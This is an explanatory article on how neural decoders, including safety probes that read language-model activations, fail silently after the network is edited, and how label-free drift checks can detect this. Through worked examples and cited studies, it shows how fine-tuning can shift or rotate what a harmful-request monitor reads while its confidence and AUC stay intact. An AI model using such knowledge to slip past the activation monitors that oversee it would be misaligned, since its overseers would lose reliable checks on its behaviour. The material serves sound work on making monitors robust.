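# Detecting silent failure of a neural decoder after its network has been modified

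## How a decoder can fail without showing it

A neural decoder infers some property of a mind or network from its internal activity. Some decoders turn the firing of cells in a paralysed person's motor cortex into cursor movements. Others, which engineers usually call probes, flag harmful requests from the internal activity of a language model. To train a decoder, researchers record activity when they know the right answer, and a fitting procedure finds the pattern that goes with it. The pattern is specific to the network it came from. If someone later changes the network, the decoder will still produce an answer from the new activity but may fail silently, meaning that the answer no longer has anything to do with the property.

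In the hypothetical case behind this subject, researchers train a decoder on a person's brain to detect an attitude, such as aversion to deceiving people. They build a software emulation of that brain, and then somebody edits the emulation, perhaps to remove a phobia or repair a fault in the scan. The people responsible for the emulation want to know whether the edit changed its values. They run the old decoder, get the same reading as before, and have to decide whether that reading is still evidence of the attitude. The answer could matter a good deal. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines the hope that emulations might scale up trusted human thinking during a critical period in the development of AI, and an emulation whose values nobody can check would be hard to trust in that role.

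### What brain emulation is and where it stands

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. It distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The distinction matters for decoders because only an emulation gives any reason to expect that a decoder trained on the brain will work on the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom also argued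 that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it, given enough low-level data and the local rules by which its parts change state. The people running an emulation might therefore have a record of every simulated neuron but need a decoder to find out which of them carry an aversion to deceit.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom called brain emulation "only a theoretical technology", and for humans it still is. Zanichelli and colleagues place work on the mouse and human brains at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and human checkers had fully corrected 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Work on the fruit fly is much further along. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain announced a complete wiring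 diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, in *A connectomics milestone*. They describe modelling a human brain, which has about half a million times as many neurons, as out of reach.

No one has yet emulated even a fly's brain. Eon Systems announced in 2026 that it had "uploaded" one, which then made a virtual body walk. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a worm's wiring diagram could be trained to make the same kind of body walk, so the walking was weak evidence of a faithful fly brain. Eon's head of engineering conceded that the model was not a full copy. Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", and pointed out that a wiring diagram counts the connections between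 neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model trained on some 14,000 hours of imaging from about 100 people. Such imaging cannot resolve single neurons, so the twin would be a simulation in the sense above. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades off.

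Nobody can test a values decoder on an edited emulation of a person, so the evidence has to come from two substitutes, brain implants and language models. Brain implants record from living human neurons, and their users depend on the decoders. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 73 sessions over five years in which one man, known as T5, steered a cursor through electrodes in his motor cortex. But the changes in his recordings were drift rather than deliberate edits, and the decoder read intended movements, which are very different from values. Language models can be edited deliberately. Researchers have access to every weight of an open model, can present the same prompts before and after a change, and can repeat the experiment as often as their budget allows. *Do Activation Monitors Survive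 Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes in 2,520 combinations of model, task, edit, layer and training sample. However, findings from language models may not hold for brains.

### Activations, scores and thresholds

An activation is a number that measures how strongly one unit of a network is responding at a given moment. For T5, the units are 192 electrode channels, and the activations come from the firing of nearby cells. In a language model, the activations are the values inside one layer as it processes a word, and there may be thousands of them. In both cases, the state of the network at that moment is a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

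Most of the decoders discussed here are linear. A linear decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here the a's are activations and the w's are weights learned in training. The decoder compares the score with a threshold to get a yes or no. The weights define one direction in the space, and the score measures how far along it the current state lies. Changes in activity at right angles to that direction, however large, do not alter the score.

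Two common measures of such a decoder's performance are accuracy and AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of answers that are right at the chosen threshold. AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that an edit which shifts every score by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged but can move cases across the threshold, and so can change accuracy.

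A frozen decoder keeps its original weights and threshold while the network it reads from is edited. The natural comparison is a refit decoder, which is trained from scratch on the edited network's activity. If the refit decoder performs well and the frozen one performs badly, the information is still in the network, but not where the frozen decoder reads it.

### Two kinds of label

Accuracy, AUC and refitting all need cases labelled with a known right answer. What the label describes matters a great deal.

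A stimulus label describes the network's input. Duan trained a harmfulness probe on prompts labeled for harm, and a privacy probe on texts that did or did not contain personal information. Even his refusal-compliance probe, whose name suggests that it measures the model's disposition, learned to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Editing the model doesn't change these labels. A request for help with a poisoning is still harmful after the edit, so a researcher can run the same prompts through the edited model and count the probe's mistakes.

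A state label is a fact about the mind itself, such as what it wants or is averse to. The prompt alone does not determine the label, because two minds can read the same proposal to deceive a friend and differ in whether they are averse to it.

The cursor experiments fall between these two cases. The target shown to T5 was known and he was trying to reach it, so its position was a good proxy for his intention. The proxy depends on a cooperative participant and a task with set targets. When Wilson and colleagues retrained decoders on recordings of a second man writing emails and browsing the web, they had to return to structured blocks with known targets to measure how well the retrained decoders worked.

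The keepers of the edited emulation are in a worse position. They may have had reasonably good state labels for the original person, based on years of acquaintance and on what the person said and chose, but the edit puts those labels in doubt. They can show the emulation the same proposals as before, and they know the content of each one, but they were hoping to use the decoder to find out whether the emulation is still averse to it.

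### Three edits that leave the attitudes alone

A decoder that reads only two activations can illustrate the possible failures exactly. Each state of the mind is then a point on a plane. The states are scattered around (+1, 0) when the mind is averse to a proposal and around (−1, 0) when it is indifferent. They are normally distributed around these points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, and the two attitudes are equally common. The decoder's score is the first coordinate, and a score above the threshold of 0 counts as "averse".

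The decoder misreads an averse state only if the state's first coordinate falls more than 1, or two standard deviations, below the centre of its cluster. This happens 2.3 percent of the time. It misreads indifferent states equally often, when the first coordinate is more than 1 above the centre of their cluster. Accuracy is therefore 97.7 percent, and the AUC is 0.998.

Suppose someone edits the network but not the decoder. Each of the three edits below moves every point rigidly, as if sliding or turning the sheet, so the two clusters keep their shape and their distance from each other. The attitudes do not change, provided the edit also adjusts the connections leading out of these units so that the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

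**Edit A** shifts every state by +1 along the first coordinate. Averse states now centre on +2, and almost all are still classified as averse. Indifferent states centre on 0, at the threshold, so half of them are classified as averse too. Accuracy drops to 75 percent. The AUC stays at 0.998 because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, and moving the threshold to +1 would restore the original accuracy. The errors are false reports of aversion, which is the worse direction for keepers who hope to find it. The frozen decoder now classifies 75 percent of cases as averse, when the true figure is 50 percent.

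Something close to edit A happens in practice. In the worst case that Shire and Kim measured, a frozen probe went from flagging about 1 percent of harmless prompts to flagging 15 percent after a model update, while the AUC hardly changed. In T5's recordings, a channel's average firing could change while its preferred direction of movement stayed the same. Wilson and colleagues show an old decoder that, on a day when this had happened, fit the data worse than guessing the average every time (an R² of −0.21, where 1 is perfect). Correcting the averages alone raised the R² to 0.23.

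**Edit B** rotates the sheet by 90 degrees, moving the averse cluster to (0, +1) and the indifferent one to (0, −1). The clusters are as far apart as before, but only along the second coordinate, which the decoder ignores. Both are centred on 0 along the first coordinate, so accuracy is 50 percent, the AUC is 0.5, and changing the threshold does not help.

The readings can still look confident, however. Many linear decoders, including Duan's, convert the score into a probability. For the two clusters before the edit, the correct conversion sets the log-odds of "averse" to eight times the score, which gives a typical reading more than 99.9 percent confidence. After the quarter-turn, the same conversion still gives the median reading about 94 percent confidence in one answer or the other, although the readings are right only half the time. Someone who checked the readings one at a time would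 therefore see a decoder that was usually confident. The change would be visible in a plot of all the scores together, where the two humps would have merged into one.

Drift in T5's motor cortex produced partial turns of this sort, short of the 90 degrees of a quarter-turn. Wilson and colleagues found that the weights of decoders fitted to sessions a week or two apart typically differed by an angle of 71 degrees, compared with 41 degrees within a single session. On one day when the cells' tuning had changed greatly, an old decoder with corrected averages had an R² of about zero, while a refit one reached 0.53. This happens in language models too. Duan found that retraining a probe on the edited model recovered most of the performance lost to fine-tuning, which suggests that the distinction had moved rather than vanished.

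**Edit C** rotates the sheet by half a turn, which swaps the positions of the averse and indifferent clusters. The decoder then classifies nearly every averse state as indifferent and vice versa. Its accuracy is 2.3 percent and its AUC is 0.002. This is the hardest of the three failures to notice without labels. The clusters have the same shape and are equally common, so swapping them leaves the sheet's average and spread unchanged, along with the two humps in the scores, the even split between the two readings and the high confidence. If labels were available, it would be the easiest to correct, since reversing every answer restores the original accuracy.

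| | Accuracy | AUC | Share read as averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 97.7% | 0.998 | 50% |
| Edit A (shift by +1) | 75% | 0.998 | 75% |
| Edit B (quarter-turn) | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Edit C (half-turn) | 2.3% | 0.002 | 50% |

Edit C was completely hidden only because the mind was averse half the time. If the mind had been averse 70 percent of the time, the share of "averse" readings would have fallen from 69 percent to 31 percent, and the keepers would have seen that something had happened. They would not have known what, because a working decoder could show the same fall if the mind had really lost much of its aversion.

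### Loud failures

A lost signal, by contrast, can be detected without knowing the mind's real attitudes. If the link between the network and the decoder breaks and every activation arrives as zero, every score is exactly 0 and the decoder gives the same answer to every proposal. A dead electrode or a file in the wrong format also tends to produce output that no working decoder would.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" on unexpected inputs, where one might hope for well-designed software to give a warning. A linear decoder can fail silently because it only multiplies and adds. These operations work on any list of numbers of the right length, and nothing checks whether the numbers still come from the network on which the decoder's weights were fitted.

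Whether a failure is noticed also depends on who can see the decoder's output. A quarter-turn error that would pass unnoticed in a decoder of attitudes is obvious in a decoder of movement, because the user sees the cursor go the wrong way. Wilson and colleagues made use of this. The user steers against the error, and the software infers the intended target from those corrections and retrains itself. An edited emulation might not help in this way. It might not see the decoder's output, and if it did and objected, the people running it would have to decide whether to believe the emulation or the decoder.

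## What counts as failure, how often it happens and what to record before the edit

Anyone who plans to rely on a decoder after an edit has to decide what counts as failure, preferably before seeing the results. Researchers have used three criteria: a fall in the frozen decoder's AUC, a change in its error rates at the fixed threshold, and a gap between its performance and a refit decoder's. A decoder can fail by one criterion but not another, so published failure rates depend heavily on which one the researchers chose.

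### Three criteria and why they disagree

Duan set his AUC criteria before his main experiment. He recorded a "big drop" when an edit lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more and an "operational failure" when the AUC ended below 0.70, and he considered only probes that started at 0.75 or above. The same drop increases errors by a larger proportion when the starting AUC is higher. One minus the AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the errors, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 increases them by a quarter.

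Shire and Kim instead set the threshold so that a probe flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts on the original model, then measured this false-positive rate again with the same threshold after the model changed. They counted the probe as damaged if the rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. They chose these limits after seeing their first scores. A probe's operating point consists of its false-positive rate and its detection rate, which is the share of harmful prompts it flags.

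Research on brain implants often uses the refit comparison. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2023) evaluates methods of restoring an old decoder's performance by measuring how far it still falls short of a new decoder trained on the same day's recordings.

As edit A showed, a uniform shift can spoil a threshold without changing the AUC. Suppose that a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. The AUC is 0.983. A threshold of 2.33, which gives an operating point like Shire and Kim's, flags 1 percent of the harmless prompts and 75 percent of the harmful ones. If an edit lowers every score by 1, the probe catches only 37 percent of harmful prompts. If the edit raises every score by 1, the probe catches 95 percent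 of them but also flags 9 percent of the harmless prompts, nine times as many as before. With a looser threshold, false positives grow by a smaller factor. A threshold that flagged 5 percent of harmless prompts before the same upward shift would flag 26 percent afterwards, about five times as many.

The refit gap can also mislead when both decoders fail. If an edit erases the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts from the network, the frozen and refit decoders both have an AUC of 0.5, so the gap is zero. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the refit decoder works well.

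The people responsible for an edited emulation would probably need the scores themselves to stay stable, because they would compare its scores on the same proposal before and after the edit. A uniform shift in the scores would leave the AUC unchanged, but it would look like a change of attitude or could hide a real one.

### How often edits spoil the ranking

Duan started from two open chat models, Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. He trained four kinds of probe on each model, at six depths and on five overlapping samples of the training prompts. Three kinds were the harmfulness, privacy and refusal-compliance probes described earlier, and the fourth distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic prompts.

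He then made twelve edits. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and is meant to leave its output unchanged. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. Six of those came from three LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Duan tested each adapter both as an add-on and merged into the model. One adapter taught the model to follow general instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to remove personal information from text. The seventh edit, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on top of a quantized model. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, so 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations remained.

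Quantization caused a big drop in 1.9 percent of its 840 combinations and no operational failures. LoRA caused a big drop in 43 percent, whether or not it was merged, and QLoRA in 54 percent. In all three groups of fine-tuned models, about 14 percent of probes ended below 0.70. The contrast held at every cutoff for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, with quantization below 7 percent and every kind of fine-tuning above 35 percent.

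These percentages look more precise than they are. The 1,680 fine-tuning results come from only 14 edited models, and an adapter spoiled nearly all the same probes whether Duan merged it or not. The figure of 43 percent therefore describes the probes in his grid, and the chance that some other fine-tuning run will spoil a given probe could be very different. It certainly varied with what the probe was reading:

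| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

A third of the results in each row come from quantization, which produced only 16 big drops in total. Among the fine-tuned models, at least 82 percent of privacy probes had a big drop, compared with at most 12 percent of refusal-compliance probes. Duan suggests that the presence of a name or phone number is a fine detail that may lie in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning edits also trained the model on personal information. But three trained it to refuse, and few refusal-compliance probes had a big drop, so editing a behaviour doesn't necessarily spoil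 the decoder for it.

Duan's type of refusal-compliance probe did worse in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which followed his set-up with XSTest, a collection in which safe questions share alarming words with unsafe ones. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a smaller one, on a few hundred examples of refusals. Ordinary frozen probes lost between 0.05 and 0.08 of AUC on the larger model and between 0.08 and 0.10 on the smaller. Quantization lowered AUC by less than 0.005 on the larger model and by up to 0.036 on the smaller. These results support the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning, but they also suggest that testing a type of probe on one set of edits is not enough to show that it is safe. Differences in the fine-tuning data or settings may explain why the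 probe did worse here than in Duan's tests.

Most of the failures Duan found were failures of the decoder by the refit criterion. He trained new probes for 42 combinations, and the median new probe recovered 98 percent of the AUC that the frozen probe had lost. He also trained the refusal adapter three times from different random starting points. The median change in AUC differed by up to 0.024 between these runs, almost half of the 0.05 he counted as a big drop, so two edits that use the same recipe can affect a decoder differently.

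### Thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim studied successive versions of public models, including Mistral, Llama and Qwen. They trained each probe on the older version, chose the layer where it worked best on that version, and applied it unchanged to the newer one. The first nine of their 18 main cases mostly compared a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model its developer made from it. The false-positive rate at least doubled for eight of these nine probes. In the other nine cases, which mostly compared versions of models that had already had chat training, the rate doubled for two probes and changed in the opposite direction for one. The two groups also differed in their prompts and input format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

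The worst case was the step from the Mistral base model to its chat version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01 percent to 15.12 percent. If the scores were normally distributed with a constant spread, this would take an upward shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The AUC fell by 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, the largest change in either direction among the 18 cases. The detection rate rose from 40 to 79 percent. In a safety filter, the extra false positives are a nuisance because they block more harmless requests.

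The opposite failure occurred between two later versions of Mistral's chat model. Detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365 while the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973, much as in the calculation above when every score dropped by 1. The AUC fell slightly in both Mistral cases, even though one probe had become far too sensitive and the other not nearly sensitive enough, so the AUC changes could not have revealed either problem. Duan's criteria would have passed all 18 probes. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, those criteria caught about 2 percent of the damaged thresholds.

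The failure rate also depends on how strict the threshold is. When Shire and Kim allowed 5 percent false positives, six of the 18 cases counted as damaged, compared with 11 at 1 percent. The five cases that changed category had all been fairly close to the limit.

A short edit can do more damage to a decoder's calibration than a long one. The same team fine-tuned Mistral on data meant to make it safer and measured the false-positive rate at every second layer. The rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 training steps and about 10 times after 100. With general instruction data, the worst layer's rate was only 1.6 times the target after 25 steps. Even a light edit to repair an emulation's moral attitudes could therefore leave a decoder of those attitudes miscalibrated.

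Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Feature Drift* of why the ranking so often survives. They found that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning, but the distribution of their activations changes. A probe that reads such a feature could keep ranking prompts correctly while its scores shift relative to the threshold.

### Why some probes survived heavier training

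Some frozen probes keep their AUC even when the new model has had far more training than a LoRA adapter provides. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used the 450 XSTest prompts to train probes on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. He applied each probe to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had produced by distillation, in this case training on some 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

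The AUC on held-out XSTest prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts not used in training, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. None of the eight successors came near Duan's limit of a 0.05 drop. However, the XSTest sample was small, and Tsatsos describes the result as similar accuracy, not proof that nothing was lost. The OR-Bench result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four probes started below 0.75 there, too low for Duan to have included them.

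Several differences in method might explain why Duan found so many failures and Tsatsos none:

- Tsatsos chose the layer where a simple version of the probe worked best on the base model, whereas Duan counted probes at six fixed depths. Shire and Kim, who also chose the best layer, found AUC losses of up to 0.11 elsewhere in the same networks. Layer choice is probably not the whole explanation, because Tsatsos tried a simpler kind of probe at every layer and its worst loss was 0.03.
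- Duan read the activations at the very last token (a word or piece of a word) of a prompt in chat format. Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of plain text, which may smooth out changes that fine-tuning makes at one position.
- The successors in Tsatsos's study separated the two kinds of prompt more clearly than their base models did. A refit probe on the successor beat the original probe on the base model in all eight cases, by up to 0.052, and this extra separation may have made up for a poorer fit. Duan's refusal-compliance probes had a median AUC of 0.993 before any edit, which left almost no room for such a gain.

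The third difference also made the criteria clearly disagree. On the chat version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the frozen probe's AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, so the update improved the frozen probe by the first criterion. A refit probe reached 0.951, so the frozen probe was 0.025 short by the refit criterion.

The operating point also shifted. Tsatsos found that, at their default thresholds, probes on the base models flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were benign, while the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent on the distilled models. Shire and Kim saw a similar change after the Mistral update that caused their worst failure, when the share of safe XSTest prompts flagged at one middle layer rose from 5 to 48 percent. A fixed threshold was unreliable in both studies that tested one, so the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos is mostly about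 ranking.

### How fast decoders decay in living brains

Decoders for brain implants lose accuracy over time even without any edit. Ma and colleagues trained decoders on recordings from six monkeys and tested them on other days, over periods of about 30 to 100 days. The decoders consistently failed to predict muscle activity or hand movement accurately, and their accuracy could drop substantially within a few days, although the monkeys kept performing their tasks about as well as before.

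In T5's recordings, Wilson and colleagues found that a gap of one to two weeks lowered the median R² from 0.39 to 0.21. They also measured the constant pull an outdated decoder puts on the cursor, as a fraction of the signal the user produces when pushing hardest. This pull averaged between 0.12 and 0.24 within a session, but after one to two weeks its median was about 0.79, enough to make control almost impossible. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* notes that users often have to repeat a calibration task to restore good control.

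Some of this decay happens because electrodes move and wear out, and an emulation has no electrodes. But a brain also changes as it learns, and an emulation that kept learning could presumably drift away from its decoder too. If researchers edited the emulation and tested the decoder a month later, they could not tell how much of any decline came from the edit rather than from learning. An unedited copy run for the same month would give them a comparison.

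None of these experiments tested a decoder of attitudes. The language-model studies all used stimulus labels, and Tsatsos says his labels describe what a well-calibrated model should refuse rather than what the models did. The implant studies compared decoders with known targets or recorded movements. The failure rates from both groups of studies are good evidence that edits and time can shift a readout, but they don't give the probability that an edit will make a decoder of aversion to deceit fail. An edit can also make old state labels wrong, so an AUC based on those labels could count the decoder's correct readings as mistakes.

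### What to record before the edit

Most of the available checks compare the edited network with the original, and after the edit the original may no longer exist. Keeping a full copy of it is the best protection, because the copy can respond to new stimuli later. Whether or not they can keep one, the people making the edit should store the following:

- The stimuli, exactly as the network received them. In three of Shire and Kim's cases the new release also changed the standard text around each prompt, and they could not tell how much of the shift in scores came from that. For an emulation, the record should include its simulated surroundings and the state from which each run began.
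- Enough stimuli to measure rare errors. If the true false-positive rate is 1 percent, a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts will usually contain anywhere from 4 to 16 false positives. Shire and Kim repeatedly redrew samples of this size, and for five of the seven updates that they examined in this way, the frozen threshold missed its 1 percent target by no more than the ordinary variation on the original model could explain. With a 5 percent target, the damage stood out in six of the seven.
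- Some neutral stimuli. An emulation should be indifferent to a choice between two identical mugs after almost any edit, so a reading of "averse" there is probably a false positive.
- The raw activity, from as much of the network as storage allows. Later comparisons may need activity that the decoder ignored.
- The decoder's scores as well as its yes-or-no answers, along with its weights, its threshold and the constants that it uses to rescale the activity. A shift may be obvious in the scores before it moves many cases across the threshold.
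- The decoder's training data, and several decoders trained on different parts of it. Tsatsos compared the weights of old and new probes but had not measured how much two probes trained on the same model would differ, so he could not say how much of the difference came from the update.
- Behaviour in response to the same stimuli. Because their monkeys' movements had stayed stable, Ma and colleagues could attribute the decoders' decline to changes in the recorded neurons.
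- Repeat runs of the unedited network on different days, with the same stimuli. The 71-degree difference between T5's decoders from different weeks would be hard to interpret without the 41 degrees found within a single session.
- Sham edits, which go through the steps of an edit but leave the network's weights as they were. Shire and Kim attached an untrained adapter to Mistral and confirmed that the activations stayed identical at all 17 layers they examined. They also ran one set of weights on two kinds of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers, yet the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3 percent of its value, so a difference in raw activity doesn't by itself mean that the decoder has failed.

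## Comparing activation distributions before and after the edit

If the keepers of an edited emulation have a stored reference set, they can start by presenting the same stimuli to the edited network and measuring how far the distribution of its activity, or of the decoder's scores, has moved from the stored one. This simple check is label-free, meaning it uses no knowledge of what the mind values. A large shift is a reason to suspect the decoder, but the keepers cannot tell from its size alone how many readings have become wrong.

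### Setting up the comparison

The keepers have to choose whether to compare all the recorded activity, only the part that the decoder reads, or only the decoder's output. For a linear decoder with one direction, the score captures everything the decoder reads. The final yes-or-no answers contain much less information, and the proportion of yes answers would not have revealed edit B, the quarter-turn in the two-activation example.

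The comparison also needs a reference from a period when the decoder was working, and a window of new activity to compare with it. A short window may contain an unusual mix of stimuli, while a long one can average over changes within it. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025), researchers kept a finger-movement decoder unchanged and used it until the participant could no longer complete trials reliably. This took 20 minutes on one day and 53 on another, so an hour-long window would have mixed activity from periods of good and unreliable control. An emulation should be easier, because the people running it know when the edit took place and can restart it from the same saved state before each stimulus.

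### Two measures of distance

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as outcomes that are common under P become rare under Q. Suppose that a decoder answered "averse" to half of the proposals before an edit and to three quarters of them afterwards. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25), or 0.14. Swapping P and Q gives 0.13, so the keepers should always calculate it in the same direction.

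Activity with many dimensions has far too many possible states for anyone to estimate the probability of each. A common shortcut is to treat both distributions as normal and use only their means and spreads. In one dimension, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ before the edit and μ₂ and σ₂ after it, the formula becomes

D = ½ [σ₁²/σ₂² + (μ₂ − μ₁)²/σ₂² − 1 + ln(σ₂²/σ₁²)]

With several dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances, so the measure also reflects how the activations vary together.

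The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works on a single number per case, such as the decoder's score. At every cutoff, it compares the share of pre-edit scores below the cutoff with the share of post-edit scores below it, and the test statistic is the largest gap. With 100 scores on each side, identical distributions would produce a gap above 0.19 in about 5 percent of comparisons. With 1,000 on each side, the corresponding gap is 0.06.

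In the earlier example, the variance along the first coordinate is 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from the spread within each cluster and 1 from the distance between the clusters. Edit A moves the mean by 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, so the divergence is 1²/(2 × 1.25), or 0.4.

| | Divergence (both activations) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap (scores) | Scores within 0.5 of the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
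| Before any edit | 0 | 0 | 16% | 97.7% |
| Edit A (shift by +1) | 0.4 | 0.34 | 34% | 75% |
| Edit B (quarter-turn) | 1.6 | 0.28 | 68% | 50% |
| Edit C (half-turn) | 0 | 0 | 16% | 2.3% |

Both measures detect edits A and B, and 100 readings from before the edit and 100 from after would usually be enough for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect either one. But the gap is larger for edit A, even though edit B does more harm. Both measures are exactly zero for edit C, as any measure that compares only the two distributions would be.

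The idea of measuring the share of scores near the threshold comes from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), which proposes monitoring the region where a classifier is least certain. On ten datasets, this method gave significantly fewer false alarms than methods that monitored all the classifier's inputs. The share of scores near the threshold, too, misses edit C.

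### MINDFUL: tracking decoders in two people

The best evidence that such a distance can track a decoder's performance in humans comes from MINDFUL, a method that Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*. They studied T5 and a second man with paralysis, T11, as each steered a cursor to known targets with a fixed decoder. T11 used a recurrent neural network in 15 sessions over 142 days, and T5 used a linear decoder in six sessions over 28 days.

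Pun and colleagues measured performance by angular error, the angle between the direction the decoder moved the cursor and the straight line to the target. An error of 0 degrees is perfect, and random movement would average 90. T11's error averaged about 27 degrees for the first three months and 88 degrees after that, barely better than random. T5's rose from about 40 degrees in the first three sessions to 59 in the last three.

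The researchers reduced the recorded activity to five principal components, which are the directions along which the reference activity varied most. To these they added the decoder's two-dimensional velocity output and its value 20 milliseconds earlier, for a total of nine numbers at each moment. The reference consisted of moments from the first session, or the first two for T5, when the angular error was below 4 degrees. They then took a 60-second window, moved it forward one second at a time, and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference and each window from the means and covariances. Finally, they compared the divergence with the median angular error in the same window:

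| What they monitored | Correlation with error, T11 | Correlation with error, T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity (five components) | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Decoder output | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Decoder output and its previous value | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| All nine numbers | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, which here is 86 percent for T11 and 52 percent for T5. Activity was better to monitor in one man and decoder output in the other, so monitoring both is the sensible default.

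The correlation levelled off once windows reached about 60 seconds, because shorter windows partly reflected which way the user happened to be moving. It fell when the reference came from periods of poor control, especially for T5, but a reference recorded while T11 browsed the web still worked well, even though no one knew his targets. The divergence ranged up to about 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5, so an alarm threshold that suits one user may not suit another.

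These correlations are impressive, but there are several reasons why the method might do worse on an edited emulation.

The researchers could validate the divergence measure only because they knew the targets. Without them, they could have tracked the divergence but not known what level indicated a problem. The people who maintain an emulation have no equivalent of these targets when they decode aversion to deceit.

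A decoder's performance depends on activity and intention jointly, but the divergence measures only activity. Pun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure was not guaranteed to work. It worked because the distribution of activity usually changed when the tuning of the recorded cells changed between sessions. The correlation between divergence and tuning similarity was −0.81 for T11 and −0.78 for T5. These changes came from natural drift and wear in two motor cortices, and a deliberate edit need not change tuning and the distribution of activity together.

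The users' reactions to bad control may have increased the divergence. A user who sees the cursor veer left may try harder to move it right, or stop trying for a moment, and either reaction changes the user's brain activity. An emulation that never sees its decoder's output would not react this way, so the same failure might produce a smaller divergence.

The method also could not detect a steady shift like edit A, because the researchers first rescaled each channel by its mean and spread over the previous three minutes, which removes such a shift. This made sense for implants whose software was already correcting these shifts. For checking a frozen decoder, it is better to rescale the new activity with the constants stored before the edit, so that any shift stays visible.

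The windows provide less evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds and all of them come from 21 sessions. For T11, much of the correlation may reflect a single contrast between three good months and the bad weeks that followed. No one appears to have published a replication in other people. The closest later work, by Wilson and colleagues, also used recordings from T5 and T11, and it focused on repairing decoders rather than detecting when they need repair.

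### Estimating the error rate at the threshold

A general measure of distance responds to change anywhere in the distribution, but a decoder with a fixed threshold goes wrong only when cases cross it. Shire and Kim therefore designed a check for the language-model updates described earlier that estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed. It uses the scores of stored harmless prompts:

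G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₂)/σ₂)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)]

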